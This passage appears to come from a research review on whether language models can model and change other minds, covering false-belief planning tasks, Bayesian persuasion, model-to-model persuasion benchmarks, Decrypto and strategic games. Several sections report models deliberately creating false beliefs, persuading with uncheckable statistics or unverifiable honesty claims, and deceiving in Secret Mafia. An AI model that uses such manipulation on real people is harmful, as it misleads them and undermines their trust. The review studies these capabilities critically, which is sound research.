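A program with no knowledge of people could pass these tasks. Software from a field called epistemic planning finds sequences of actions that lead to goals about what agents know or believe. According to *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021), most search-based programs of this kind restrict the problem, for example by limiting how deeply beliefs can be nested, which lets some of them translate it into an ordinary planning problem.

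GPT-5 had to do more than such a program because it worked from a description in words. But the rules for how beliefs form are simple and fixed, so it didn't have to predict how a real person would react. Olivia goes wherever the model sends her, while a real colleague sent out of the conference room and called back a minute later might ask why, or look in the drawer.

The tasks also leave out desires. A model succeeds if Olivia has the required belief, whatever she does next. Grace needed more, because a belief about free T-shirts would make Harold go south only if he wanted one. GPT-5's score is therefore evidence that it can plan changes to informational states, but not that it can work out or change what someone wants, or use a new belief to change what someone does.

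Models may also be copying the story of Sally and Anne, which appears many times in their training text. As in the story, a model could create a false belief by letting someone see an object, sending them out and moving it, without understanding why this works. Copying the story would help less on tasks with three goals, where a move that achieves one goal can ruin another, so GPT-5's pass rate of 60% to 70% on those tasks is better evidence of planning than its success with single goals. Most of the other models failed more than half of the false-belief tasks, even though they must have been trained on the same story.

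*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, answers questions about such stories. The researchers studied the model's attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They took the output of a single head from one story and inserted it while the model was reading another, to see whether the answer changed. One group of heads responded to whether a character's belief still matched the facts. Largely the same heads responded when the researchers replaced the belief with an out-of-date photograph, or with a copy of a list in a computer program whose original had since changed. The effects of the heads correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, and at 0.90 between beliefs and code. Adding the signal for an out-of-date photograph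 to a story about a belief changed the answer at least as much as adding the signal for a false belief did.

These models may therefore treat Sally as an out-of-date copy of the world, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether they also do something specific to beliefs. Nobody has shown that GPT-5 works the same way. If it does, this would be a good causal model for the tasks with Olivia, because the program also treats her as a copy of the world. One can make such a copy out of date by cutting it off from the world and then changing the world. This causal model would fail with people who draw their own conclusions from what they see.

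In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) told one agent which of two boxes hid a reward and had it guide or mislead a second agent, which had to draw conclusions from the first agent's movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. They tested 11 open models that process both images and text. Most failed to give nonverbal signals that pointed consistently to either box, and the second agent often didn't respond even to clear signals. None of the models had more than 15 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

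### Whether the true-belief advantage is reassuring

All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this "a positive signal for alignment efforts", since it suggests that models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. Prolific calls it "a modest piece of reassurance" in its summary of the study.

The results give little support for this. The simplest explanation for the advantage is that true beliefs are easier to produce. To make Olivia believe correctly that the laptop is in the break room, a model can just take her and the laptop there, without considering what she sees. The Haiku models probably did something like this, since they passed more than 85% of the true-belief tasks and only one of the 440 false-belief tasks. People also did 35 points worse on false beliefs, although they are clearly able to deceive.

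The advantage also seems to shrink as models improve. It was 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8 for GPT-5, as the researchers point out when they discuss the risks. If the difficulty of producing false beliefs offers any protection, most of that protection is already gone with the most capable model tested. False beliefs also aren't always harmful. Someone planning a surprise party needs to create one. A swindler can also do a lot of damage by telling carefully selected truths.

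The advantage would be more reassuring if models could produce false beliefs but tended not to. This is the distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a paper Slater also worked on, express it mathematically. They use a standard formula for the probability that a system with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b:

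P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply it rises. More capability never lowers the chance of success. With a propensity, a system can have too much or too little, so they multiply two such curves:

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only if θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In one of their examples, a system chooses between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, but a very cautious system would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500, even if both could calculate the averages.

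A system that is disinclined to do something can therefore look unable to do it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a system with excellent communication skills may fail at persuasion if it has little tendency to manipulate. Similarly, a model reluctant to mislead Olivia might fail false-belief tasks it could solve. Such reluctance is unlikely to explain much of the gap here, because moving a laptop in a made-up office is hardly a lie and people showed a similar gap.

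Researchers could check whether the reason for a goal affects a model's performance by keeping the rooms and required moves the same and changing only the reason, such as hiding a birthday present or hiding stolen goods. If a model passed with the present and failed with the stolen goods, lack of ability could not explain the failure. The existing tasks give no reasons for the goal. Slater and colleagues accept that their results don't show when a model would try to create a false belief, and a high score shows only that it can do so when told to.

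### Nothing to find out

GPT-5's 80% is consistent with o3 almost never winning against the program in the Hidden condition of MindGames, because success there depends on elicitation and the tasks with Olivia require none. Everyone in these tasks starts in the same room, so the model can work out what each person believes after every move. This makes the tasks more like the Revealed condition, where o3 did well.

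Part of the difference may be that GPT-5 is a better planner than o3, since no published study seems to have tested both models on both tasks. Still, the results from *EnactToM* suggest that missing information matters. The benchmark includes only tasks that a team of agents completed when every agent could see all the private information. When that information was hidden, GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5, completed only 17.5% of the standard tasks. Juneja and colleagues traced 93% of a sample of failures to problems such as not giving a partner information it needed.

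A small change to the tasks with Olivia would test elicitation directly. She could arrive from another room, where she may have heard that the laptop is in the cabinet. The planner would then need to ask her where she thinks it is before deciding what to let her see.

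## Strategic games and persuasion between models

Real listeners often consider why someone is trying to influence them. A buyer who knows that the seller wants a sale will discount what he says, so the seller has to plan for a listener who is also reasoning about him. By contrast, Olivia doesn't consider why someone has sent her out of the conference room, and the program in the MindGames persuasion task doesn't infer why a persuader praised one proposal and ignored the others.

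### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much a self-interested sender can influence such a listener. In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must report the result whatever it is. The judge knows which investigation he chose. In effect, the prosecutor commits to a rule that fixes how likely each report is if the defendant is guilty and if the defendant is innocent.

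If he investigates nothing, the judge never convicts. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. A less accurate investigation serves him better. Suppose it always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the judge's probability of guilt after an incriminating report is

P(guilty | incriminating) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

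This is at least 0.5 when 0.7q is at most 0.3, so the prosecutor sets q at 3/7, or about 0.43. His reports then incriminate all of the guilty (30% of defendants) and three sevenths of the innocent (another 30%). The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows only 30% are guilty. No reporting rule can produce more convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty.

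The judge makes no mistake in her reasoning. After an exonerating report she is certain that the defendant is innocent, so her average probability of guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation. The average stays the same under every rule, because a Bayesian can't expect evidence to move her belief in a particular direction. The prosecutor can only choose how her beliefs are spread around that average, and he makes them land exactly at her threshold as often as possible. The investigation doesn't help her, because she is right about 70% of defendants, as she would be if she acquitted everyone.

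All this depends on the prosecutor committing to a reporting rule before he sees the result. If he could choose what to report afterward, he would report incriminating evidence every time, and the judge would ignore him.

To find the best rule, the prosecutor needs to know what the judge believes and how sure she has to be to convict. Suppose her threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.75. A rule designed for 0.5 never persuades the stricter judge, so it wins 30% of the time on average, while a rule designed for 0.75 wins 40% of the time with either threshold. Eliciting her threshold first would raise his average to 50%, a gain of ten percentage points. But once somebody has done this calculation, the prosecutor can follow the rule without thinking about the judge.

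### Language models as senders

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned this theory into a test in which language models play both sender and receiver. The sender argues for a controversial claim taken from collections of human arguments, and the receiver rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The gain is the change in this rating after one message or after three rounds of conversation. The table shows average gains over 475 test cases, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the receiver.

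| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Stronger models gained more, but for single messages the receiver mattered more than the sender. One message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by 0.23 points, Qwen2.5 by 0.71 and Mistral 7B by 1.48. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters moved Mistral by 1.21 before any training in persuasion.

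Cheng and You then trained this small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its messages raised the Llama receiver's rating. Its three-round gain against that receiver rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to the 0.44 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama but far below DeepSeek-R1's. Its gains also rose against receivers it had not trained with, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 for Mistral and from 0.80 to 0.87 for Qwen2.5, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of one receiver. But a sender that had learned only which arguments usually work would also improve against all three, so the result is no evidence that it models what each receiver believes.

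The test also leaves out most of what makes the prosecutor's problem interesting, because the sender commits to nothing and argues for the claim whether or not it is true. In one published conversation, DeepSeek-R1 supported a claim about violence with precise sentencing statistics that the receiver could not check. Cheng and You prompt the receiver to update by Bayes' rule, but a Bayesian's beliefs would not be expected to rise on average across hundreds of claims. If the ratings reflect belief, the average gain of 1.27 suggests that Llama was not reasoning like the judge, unless it had initially underestimated the case for most of the claims.

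### Describing one's own honesty

A friend recommending a restaurant can't commit to a reporting rule in advance. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the commitment with a statement about the sender's own honesty. A car seller might tell a buyer that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance he will lie about it and a 20% chance he will admit it. The buyer can treat this as a reporting rule and use it to update on what he says. If the prosecutor said that he would lie about an innocent defendant three times in seven, and the judge believed him, her calculation would be the same as before.

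The buyer has no reason to believe the seller, because a seller who always lies could make the same statement. A fully rational buyer would therefore ignore it. He et al. acknowledge that they model a rhetorical tactic in a single message, not a repeated game in which the buyer could check the seller's statements.

The experiment used eight models as persuaders and five as receivers, on 100 everyday scenarios. The receiver accepts or rejects a proposal that, without further information, is slightly bad for it on average. In one version of the task, a persuader using the Bayesian method is given the receiver's probabilities and payoffs. In the other, it has to infer them from the story. The table shows how often the receiver accepted.

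| Persuader's method | Numbers supplied | Numbers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with formulas | 82% | 82% |
| Bayesian, in plain language | 77% | 92% |
| No special strategy | 59% | 79% |
| Other persuasion strategies | 60% | 80% |

The first column overstates what the method adds, because only the Bayesian persuaders were given the numbers. Their lead of about 20 points reflects both the strategy and the extra information about the receiver's mind. In the second column, no persuader was given the numbers, and the Bayesian lead is 2 or 3 points with formulas and 12 or 13 in plain language.

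The honesty statement had little effect on acceptance. Deleting it from DeepSeek-V3.1's messages lowered acceptance from 98% to 95% in the version with formulas and from 83% to 78% in the plain-language version. Deleting the updated probabilities and the payoffs from the version with formulas lowered acceptance to 88%, still 30 points above the same model with no special strategy.

A persuader can also learn the method as a fixed procedure. After training on about 1,700 of DeepSeek-V3.1's successful attempts, a model with 0.6 billion parameters raised its acceptance rate with formulas from 51% to 95%. Such a small model probably did not learn to understand its receivers that well. The receivers were also oddly easy to persuade. Those taught Bayesian reasoning accepted 89% of the time, and 97% when the prompt told them to decide only after careful calculation. A receiver that thought carefully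 about the seller's motives should have accepted less often.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* stays closer to the original theory. According to He and colleagues, it writes the sender's rule into the receiver's prompt, so the receiver knows the rule without having to trust the sender. Language models play both sides in dialogues about recommendation letters, law enforcement and diplomacy, and a game-solving algorithm helps search for good strategies. The system reproduces results from the classic theory. Because the algorithm does part of the planning, these results don't show that a language model could find the same strategies alone.

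### What a model receiver can tell us about people

Cheng and You had 45 people read conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade Llama, and judge whether Llama's changes of opinion were reasonable. In 149 assessments, they approved of the direction of the change 77% of the time after the first round and 85% after the third. They rated how reasonable its size was at about 5 on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared the approval rates with a chance level of 50%, but there is no reason to expect people to approve of half of all changes. No one tried to persuade the 45 people themselves, and they could find Llama's change of opinion reasonable without being persuaded by the same message. They also didn't assess Mistral, whose opinion had changed about six times as much as Llama's after a single message.

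He and colleagues asked 25 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research to compare pairs of dialogues on qualities such as credibility and fluency. The volunteers favored one of the two Bayesian methods in 398 of 625 choices (64%), which the researchers present as strong support. But one of the five pairings set the two Bayesian methods against each other, so a Bayesian method was certain to win it. If each pairing supplied a fifth of the choices, that pairing accounts for 125 of the 398, and the Bayesian methods won 273 of the remaining 500 (55%), a small lead.

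Some volunteers said they hadn't checked the formulas closely, but that having them there made the argument "look very reasonable". The theory doesn't allow for this effect, because it assumes the receiver responds only to what a message reveals about the world.

Researchers can return a model receiver, unlike a person, to the same starting point and send it a different message, so they can directly measure how each message changes its choice. This would be a good way to test whether a sender adapts to what a receiver knows and wants. The results would be a poor estimate of how many people the sender would convince, because models differ so much from one another and nobody has established which of them, if any, responds like a person.

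### Being understood by one listener and not another

The board game Decrypto requires planning for two listeners on every turn, as Grace had to do when she told Harold about free T-shirts in Luke's hearing. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the game for language models.

Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a hint for the keyword matching each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, separately guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but everyone sees the code after each turn, so she gradually learns what kind of hint goes with each digit. Eve wins if Bob guesses wrong twice or she guesses right twice. Alice and Bob win if neither happens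 in eight turns.

Lupu and colleagues describe Alice's aim by extending the Rational Speech Act model:

U(hints, code) = β · log Listener(code | hints) + ε · log(1 − Eve(code | hints))

The first term rewards hints that a literal listener who knows the keywords would understand, and the second penalises hints that Eve would understand. β and ε set how much each term matters on that turn. Bob should take both terms into account. Suppose the hints fit two codes equally well, but Eve would guess the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. If β, ε and the softmax parameter are all 1, Bob gives the codes weights of 0.4 and 0.9, so he assigns the second a probability of 0.69. He favours it by reasoning about what Alice thinks Eve will think, since if Alice had meant the first code, she would probably have chosen hints that gave less away to Eve.

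The derivation concerns the best possible play, but a team can do well without representing anyone's beliefs. The researchers showed this with simple players built from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. The embedding version of Alice picks hints at random from the 16 words nearest each keyword, leaving out any that lie closer to another keyword, and Bob matches each hint to the nearest keyword. Teams of these players did better than the four language models in the same comparison because both partners followed an agreed policy and made similar word associations.

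The policy's performance collapses with a human partner. The researchers recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1 70B, which took the role of Eve. They then replayed the human hints with other players in Bob's place.

| Who interpreted the human hints | Games won | Average turns survived |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 5.5 |
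| GPT-4o | 3% | 5.2 |
| Embedding player (Word2Vec) | 0% | 2.7 |

Ten games is a very small sample, and in the replays Alice couldn't adjust her hints when a model misunderstood her. Even so, these models were probably worse than people at working out what a person meant. The human team won 20% of its games when DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Eve, the eavesdropper, and also 20% when an embedding player did. Interpreting a stranger's hints is therefore a better test of theory of mind than eavesdropping, though it also depends heavily on knowledge of culture and language.

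Lupu and colleagues also adapted two experiments from psychology. In the first, children find pencils in a sweet box and say what they had expected to be inside, or what another child would expect. In the Decrypto version, Eve guesses the keywords. The researchers then reveal them and ask, in separate prompts, what she had thought they were and what a second eavesdropper would think they were. Most models passed a lenient version, in which any answer other than the true keywords counted. No model scored above 10% on a strict version, in which the answer had to match Eve's original guess. The strict version may be too demanding, since several sets of four words can fit the same hints and a second eavesdropper might not choose the same set as Eve.

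In the second experiment, Alice gives her hints and then predicts Eve's guess. Eve found the code about 52% of the time, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would find it on nearly every turn. Lupu and colleagues fault the models for reasoning as if Eve knew the keywords and for not choosing safer hints even though they expected her to succeed.

The high rate doesn't establish this by itself. If Alice has to name a single code and Eve finds the right one half the time, naming the right code every time may be the most accurate answer. Llama, which didn't do this, had the lowest accuracy. The models' written explanations are more convincing evidence, because in them the models expected Eve to succeed even on the first turn, when she can only pick at random from 24 codes. Only Llama pointed out that her choice would be random. Asking Alice how likely Eve is to find the code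 would be a clearer test.

Reasoning models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on these tests than the older Llama. The lay summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* for the 2026 ICML conference compares the models' failures to those of children under five. This comparison is based on the original psychology experiments, not on children playing Decrypto. The models tested are now old.

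### Winning because others fail

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents to play four games. The competition is separate from Moore and colleagues' persuasion task. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players talk and then choose whether to cooperate or betray one another. In Codenames, a player gives one-word clues for a partner to interpret. In Secret Mafia, a hidden minority tries to deceive the majority.

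Rule-breaking decided many games. In the final stage, at least one player made an illegal move in 50% of Secret Mafia games, 39% of Codenames games and 8.5% of Colonel Blotto games. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because the software replaced any illegal move with cooperation. The top Secret Mafia agent among the smaller models made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. Of these games, 61 ended because an opponent forfeited. The organisers conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly measures which agents survived other agents' mistakes.

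The cleaner games don't necessarily require a model of other minds either. In a game like Colonel Blotto, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can randomise in a way that no opponent can beat on average, without paying any attention to the opponent. A network with 6.8 million parameters, tiny by language-model standards, won 78% of its Colonel Blotto games. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, finished ahead of GPT-5 across the three games other than Secret Mafia. Another team found that its trained agents kept repeating particular troop allocations and always betrayed the other player in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents had apparently learned what beat the opponents they met in training.

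Results from Secret Mafia may still reflect the difference between using information and obtaining it, because the mafia know who is on which side while the villagers have to work it out. One team raised its win rate as villagers from 16% to 60%, and won between 88% and 96% of its games as mafia. This resembles o3's results on Moore and colleagues' task, where it did well in the Revealed condition and badly in the Hidden one. But the mafia had an advantage across the whole competition, so part of the gap comes from the rules. Several teams also found that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing as mafia.

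### Working out how an opponent thinks

Sohail and colleagues used simpler games, in which they could control how deeply the opponent reasoned. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that reasons one step ahead might notice that you usually play rock and so choose paper, which you can beat with scissors. An opponent that reasons two steps ahead expects you to exploit its own habits and chooses the move that beats the one it expects from you. They programmed opponents that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead, and had models and people play 40 rounds against each kind.

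GPT-5 earned more than people did against all three opponents. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, whereas people did slightly worse and DeepSeek's chat model did much worse. Random play breaks even on average against anyone, so a player can only do better by using patterns in the opponent's moves. GPT-5 seems to have done this, since its choices were mostly those of a player reasoning one step deeper than the opponent.

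A player can exploit these regularities without representing a mind. For example, it could play whatever beats the best reply to its own most common move. This rule is about past moves, but against a one-step opponent it leads to the same choices as a belief about what the opponent expects. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people had three seconds for each move and faced all three opponents in succession, while each run of GPT-5 faced only one and never had to notice a change of opponent.

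In the researchers' second game, an employee decides each round whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. The models and people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that anticipated how the employee would react to it. GPT-5 averaged 0.53 points per round and people averaged 0.55, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37, but it averaged 0.56 when the researchers prompted it to predict the employer's move and used that prediction to choose the model's move.

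Thinking about the employer may not explain the improvement. The same prompt raised DeepSeek's score from 0.36 to 0.50, although its predictions were no better than chance, and it helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance. Without the prompt, DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which made it very easy to catch. Its score may have risen simply because its behaviour became less predictable.

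*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work on language models in games for testing whether they show strategic reasoning without isolating the mechanism behind it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) separates inferring an opponent's reasoning depth from responding to it. In one condition, the prompt describes how many steps ahead the opponent reasons. In the other, the model sees only a sample of the opponent's past moves. These resemble the Revealed and Hidden conditions, except that the model can't ask questions. The experiment includes newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and opponents that reason up to nine steps ahead. A second language model extracts the values stated in each player's written reasoning so the researchers can check the steps as well as the final move.

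A player that always reasoned to the same depth could still succeed by luck if that depth suited the opponent. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that language models keep to one depth throughout a repeated game. Researchers could test this by replacing the opponent halfway through with one that reasons to a different depth, without telling the model.

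## Systems given an explicit model of the other agent

When a language model misjudges what someone wants, it may know too little about how people behave, or it may fail to use what it knows. Researchers can distinguish these causes by giving the model an explicit procedure for reasoning about the other agent. They can also train it to imitate such a procedure. Nearly all of these systems infer mental states but don't plan how to change them.

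### Hypotheses from the model, arithmetic from Bayes' rule

In the food-truck experiments, researchers had to list every possible belief and desire in advance. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, let a language model draw up the list. Their method, LAIP, infers what a person wants in five steps:

1. The language model proposes hypotheses, such as "he likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican", and each one gets a starting probability.
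2. Taking one hypothesis at a time, the model considers what the person can see and estimates how likely he would be to take each available action if the hypothesis were true.
3. The person acts.
4. A program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.
5. The new probabilities become the starting point for his next action.

In the main test, a diner walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one that he can't see yet. When it comes into view, he turns back and eats Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is open too. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, he probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese second, but if it is open, his walk doesn't fit any firm preference. The table gives a small worked example with invented numbers, in which three hypotheses start out equally likely.

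| Hypothesis | Chance of passing the Chinese restaurant | Chance of turning back, Japanese closed | Chance of turning back, Japanese open | Result, closed | Result, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese first, then Chinese | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Chinese first | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

The test with GPT-4o used 20 hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 5%. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, LAIP gave the right hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. With the same list, GPT-4o alone gave it only 1.2%, below the starting 5%. A prompt to reason step by step raised this to 11.9%. When the restaurant was open, LAIP lowered the hypothesis to 0.3% and gave a combined 41.8% to three others that fit an aimless walk. GPT-4o alone gave those three 12.6%, below their combined starting probability of 15%.

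Gelpí and colleagues then tested seven language models on ten walks and compared their answers with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The table shows the correlations for five of the models. The second column shows the results when the language model did the calculation in step 4 itself, and the third shows the results when it went through all the steps in response to a single prompt.

| Model | LAIP | LAIP, model does the arithmetic | LAIP in one prompt | "Think step by step" | Asked directly |
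|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |

GPT-4o already did the arithmetic well, but it improved when it had to work out separately what the diner would do if each hypothesis were true. GPT-3.5 also needed help with the arithmetic.

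LAIP succeeded while relying on GPT-4o for every estimate of how a diner with given tastes would behave, so GPT-4o must already have had a usable forward model of such diners. But when asked directly, it didn't work backwards from a diner's actions to their tastes. Models had a similar problem in SimpleToM, where they predicted behaviour much better once the prompt included their own answer about what the character knew.

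LAIP helped less when the person's belief was false. On questions from MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for objects in an apartment, GPT-4 identified the person's goal 34% of the time on its own and 67.5% of the time with LAIP, compared with 74% for humans. More than half of this gain came from questions where the person's belief had just changed; accuracy on these rose from 2.7% to 80.4%. When the belief was still false, LAIP scored 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4 alone and 76.7% for humans. This is a serious gap for a planner, because these are the cases where correcting a belief might help.

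In a last example, Carol has to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise party and can't ask Alice what she likes. Carol sees Alice choose food four times, but illness or a lack of options limits three of those choices. LAIP gave a 37% probability to Alice's two true favourites, Thai and Indian food, while GPT-4o alone gave them 5% and mostly inferred that Alice liked cheap or plain food. These figures come from one invented scenario, so they are only an illustration. LAIP also only infers Alice's tastes and does not make the booking.

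### Choosing what to model

LAIP's designers decided in advance that preferences were what mattered. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated this decision too. Their system starts with the few mental variables that a language model considers essential to the question, and uses only the latest event in the story. It infers an answer and then scores the model it used:

U = −H − α · (number of mental variables)

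H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the system is certain and about 0.69 when two answers are equally likely. The second term penalises complexity. If the score is too low, the system adds whichever variable raises the score most, such as a goal or a belief. If that isn't enough, it goes back to an earlier event.

In one story, Kavya the florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. AutoToM's first model included only what she might have seen and believed, and it gave a probability of 0.5 that she thought the roses were fresh. This model scored −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM added her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't arrange roses she knew were damaged, so her action is evidence of what she believes.

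In the first version of the study, AutoToM averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it was built on. The average was 82.7% when researchers chose the variables by hand, so automating the choice lowered accuracy very little. The gain over GPT-4o was only 4.5 points on BigToM, a benchmark of short stories, but 31.5 points on MMToM-QA, where the descriptions are very long. The score AutoToM uses to choose variables is higher when the system is more confident, whether or not its answer is right. Zhang and colleagues report that the system sometimes overlooks a relevant mental variable, so it could stop at a confident wrong answer.

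Thought-tracing, by Kim and colleagues (2025), keeps a set of weighted hypotheses about what someone is thinking and updates the weights over time. LaBToM, a related system, turns statements about belief into formal expressions. For example, "Harold thinks the truck might be in the north lot" could become a condition on the probability Harold assigns to the truck being there.

AutoToM, thought-tracing and LaBToM infer mental states but do not plan how to change them. The results of AutoToM and LAIP suggest that GPT-4o encodes more information about people than its direct answers show. Translating a sentence for LaBToM is weaker evidence of this, because a model can translate a claim about someone's belief without being able to work out what that person believes.

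### Acting on what was inferred

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that uses its inferences to choose its own actions. The agent runs on GPT-4 and plays games against programmed players whose strategies it doesn't know. GPT-4 proposes hypotheses about another player, such as "always plays rock", and predicts that player's next move from each one. The agent then updates the score V of each hypothesis:

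V ← V + 0.3 · (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once its score passes 0.7. A score that starts at 0 reaches 0.76 after four correct predictions in a row, but a single mistake would then lower it to 0.23. Unlike a Bayesian probability, the score gives the most weight to recent predictions, which helps when opponents change strategy.

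In one game, two players walk around a map collecting items that stand for rock, paper or scissors, then fight a duel. Cross and colleagues compared their full agent with PlanReAct, a version that plans in the same way but doesn't form and test hypotheses about its opponent. Against an opponent that always played rock, the full agent averaged 50.5 points and PlanReAct 15.6. A second opponent always played whatever would have beaten the agent's previous choice. An agent can steer this opponent by playing rock, which makes it choose paper, and then playing scissors. Against this opponent, the full agent averaged 23.2 points and PlanReAct 21.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance with five games each.

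A third opponent comes closest to testing planning theory of mind. It tries to see what the agent is collecting and picks the counter. To beat it, an agent should pretend to go for rock, let the opponent prepare paper, and then collect scissors. This is an intervention on a belief, much like Grace's story about free T-shirts. Cross and colleagues write that they did not design their agent to do this. Their agent averaged 12.9 points against this opponent, its lowest score against any of the nine types in this game. It won those points partly because the opponent was bad at spying and often repeated itself.

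The agent did change its partners' behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some partners began by defecting, then switched to conditional cooperation after the agent defected against them. Cross and colleagues call this "corrective punishment" and say the agent persuaded its partners to cooperate. It averaged 42.1 points with one such partner, compared with 36.8 for PlanReAct. But an agent that simply retaliated and then forgave could have produced the same switch without considering what its partner believed or wanted. OPRE, a reinforcement learning system that forms no verbal hypotheses, scored 38.7 with the same partner and slightly outscored the GPT-4 agent with a less predictable version of that partner.

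Hypothetical Minds therefore goes beyond attributing mental states, but mostly by adapting to other players. GPT-4 could identify an opponent's strategy without the scoring system, but not consistently. Keeping a record of which guesses had worked made it more reliable.

### Training a model to update its beliefs

All the systems above add components around a language model, whereas Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained the model itself in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their task has five rounds. In each, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user may have a strong, weak or no preference about each. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program to calculate the exact Bayesian answer.

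After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights, where guessing would score 33%. The Bayesian program's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five, while people's rose from 39% to 47%. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters improved from 45% to 58%, but Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters stayed at 37%. Asking the models to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds made no meaningful difference.

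The researchers then trained three small models on example conversations. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian program's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds on flights and on two tasks not included in the training.

| Task | Examples used in training | Gemma 2 (9 billion) | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) |
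|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | None | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Flights | Correct answers | 61% | 62% | 53% |
| Flights | Bayesian guesses | 76% | 75% | 68% |
| Hotels | None | 37% | 41% | 36% |
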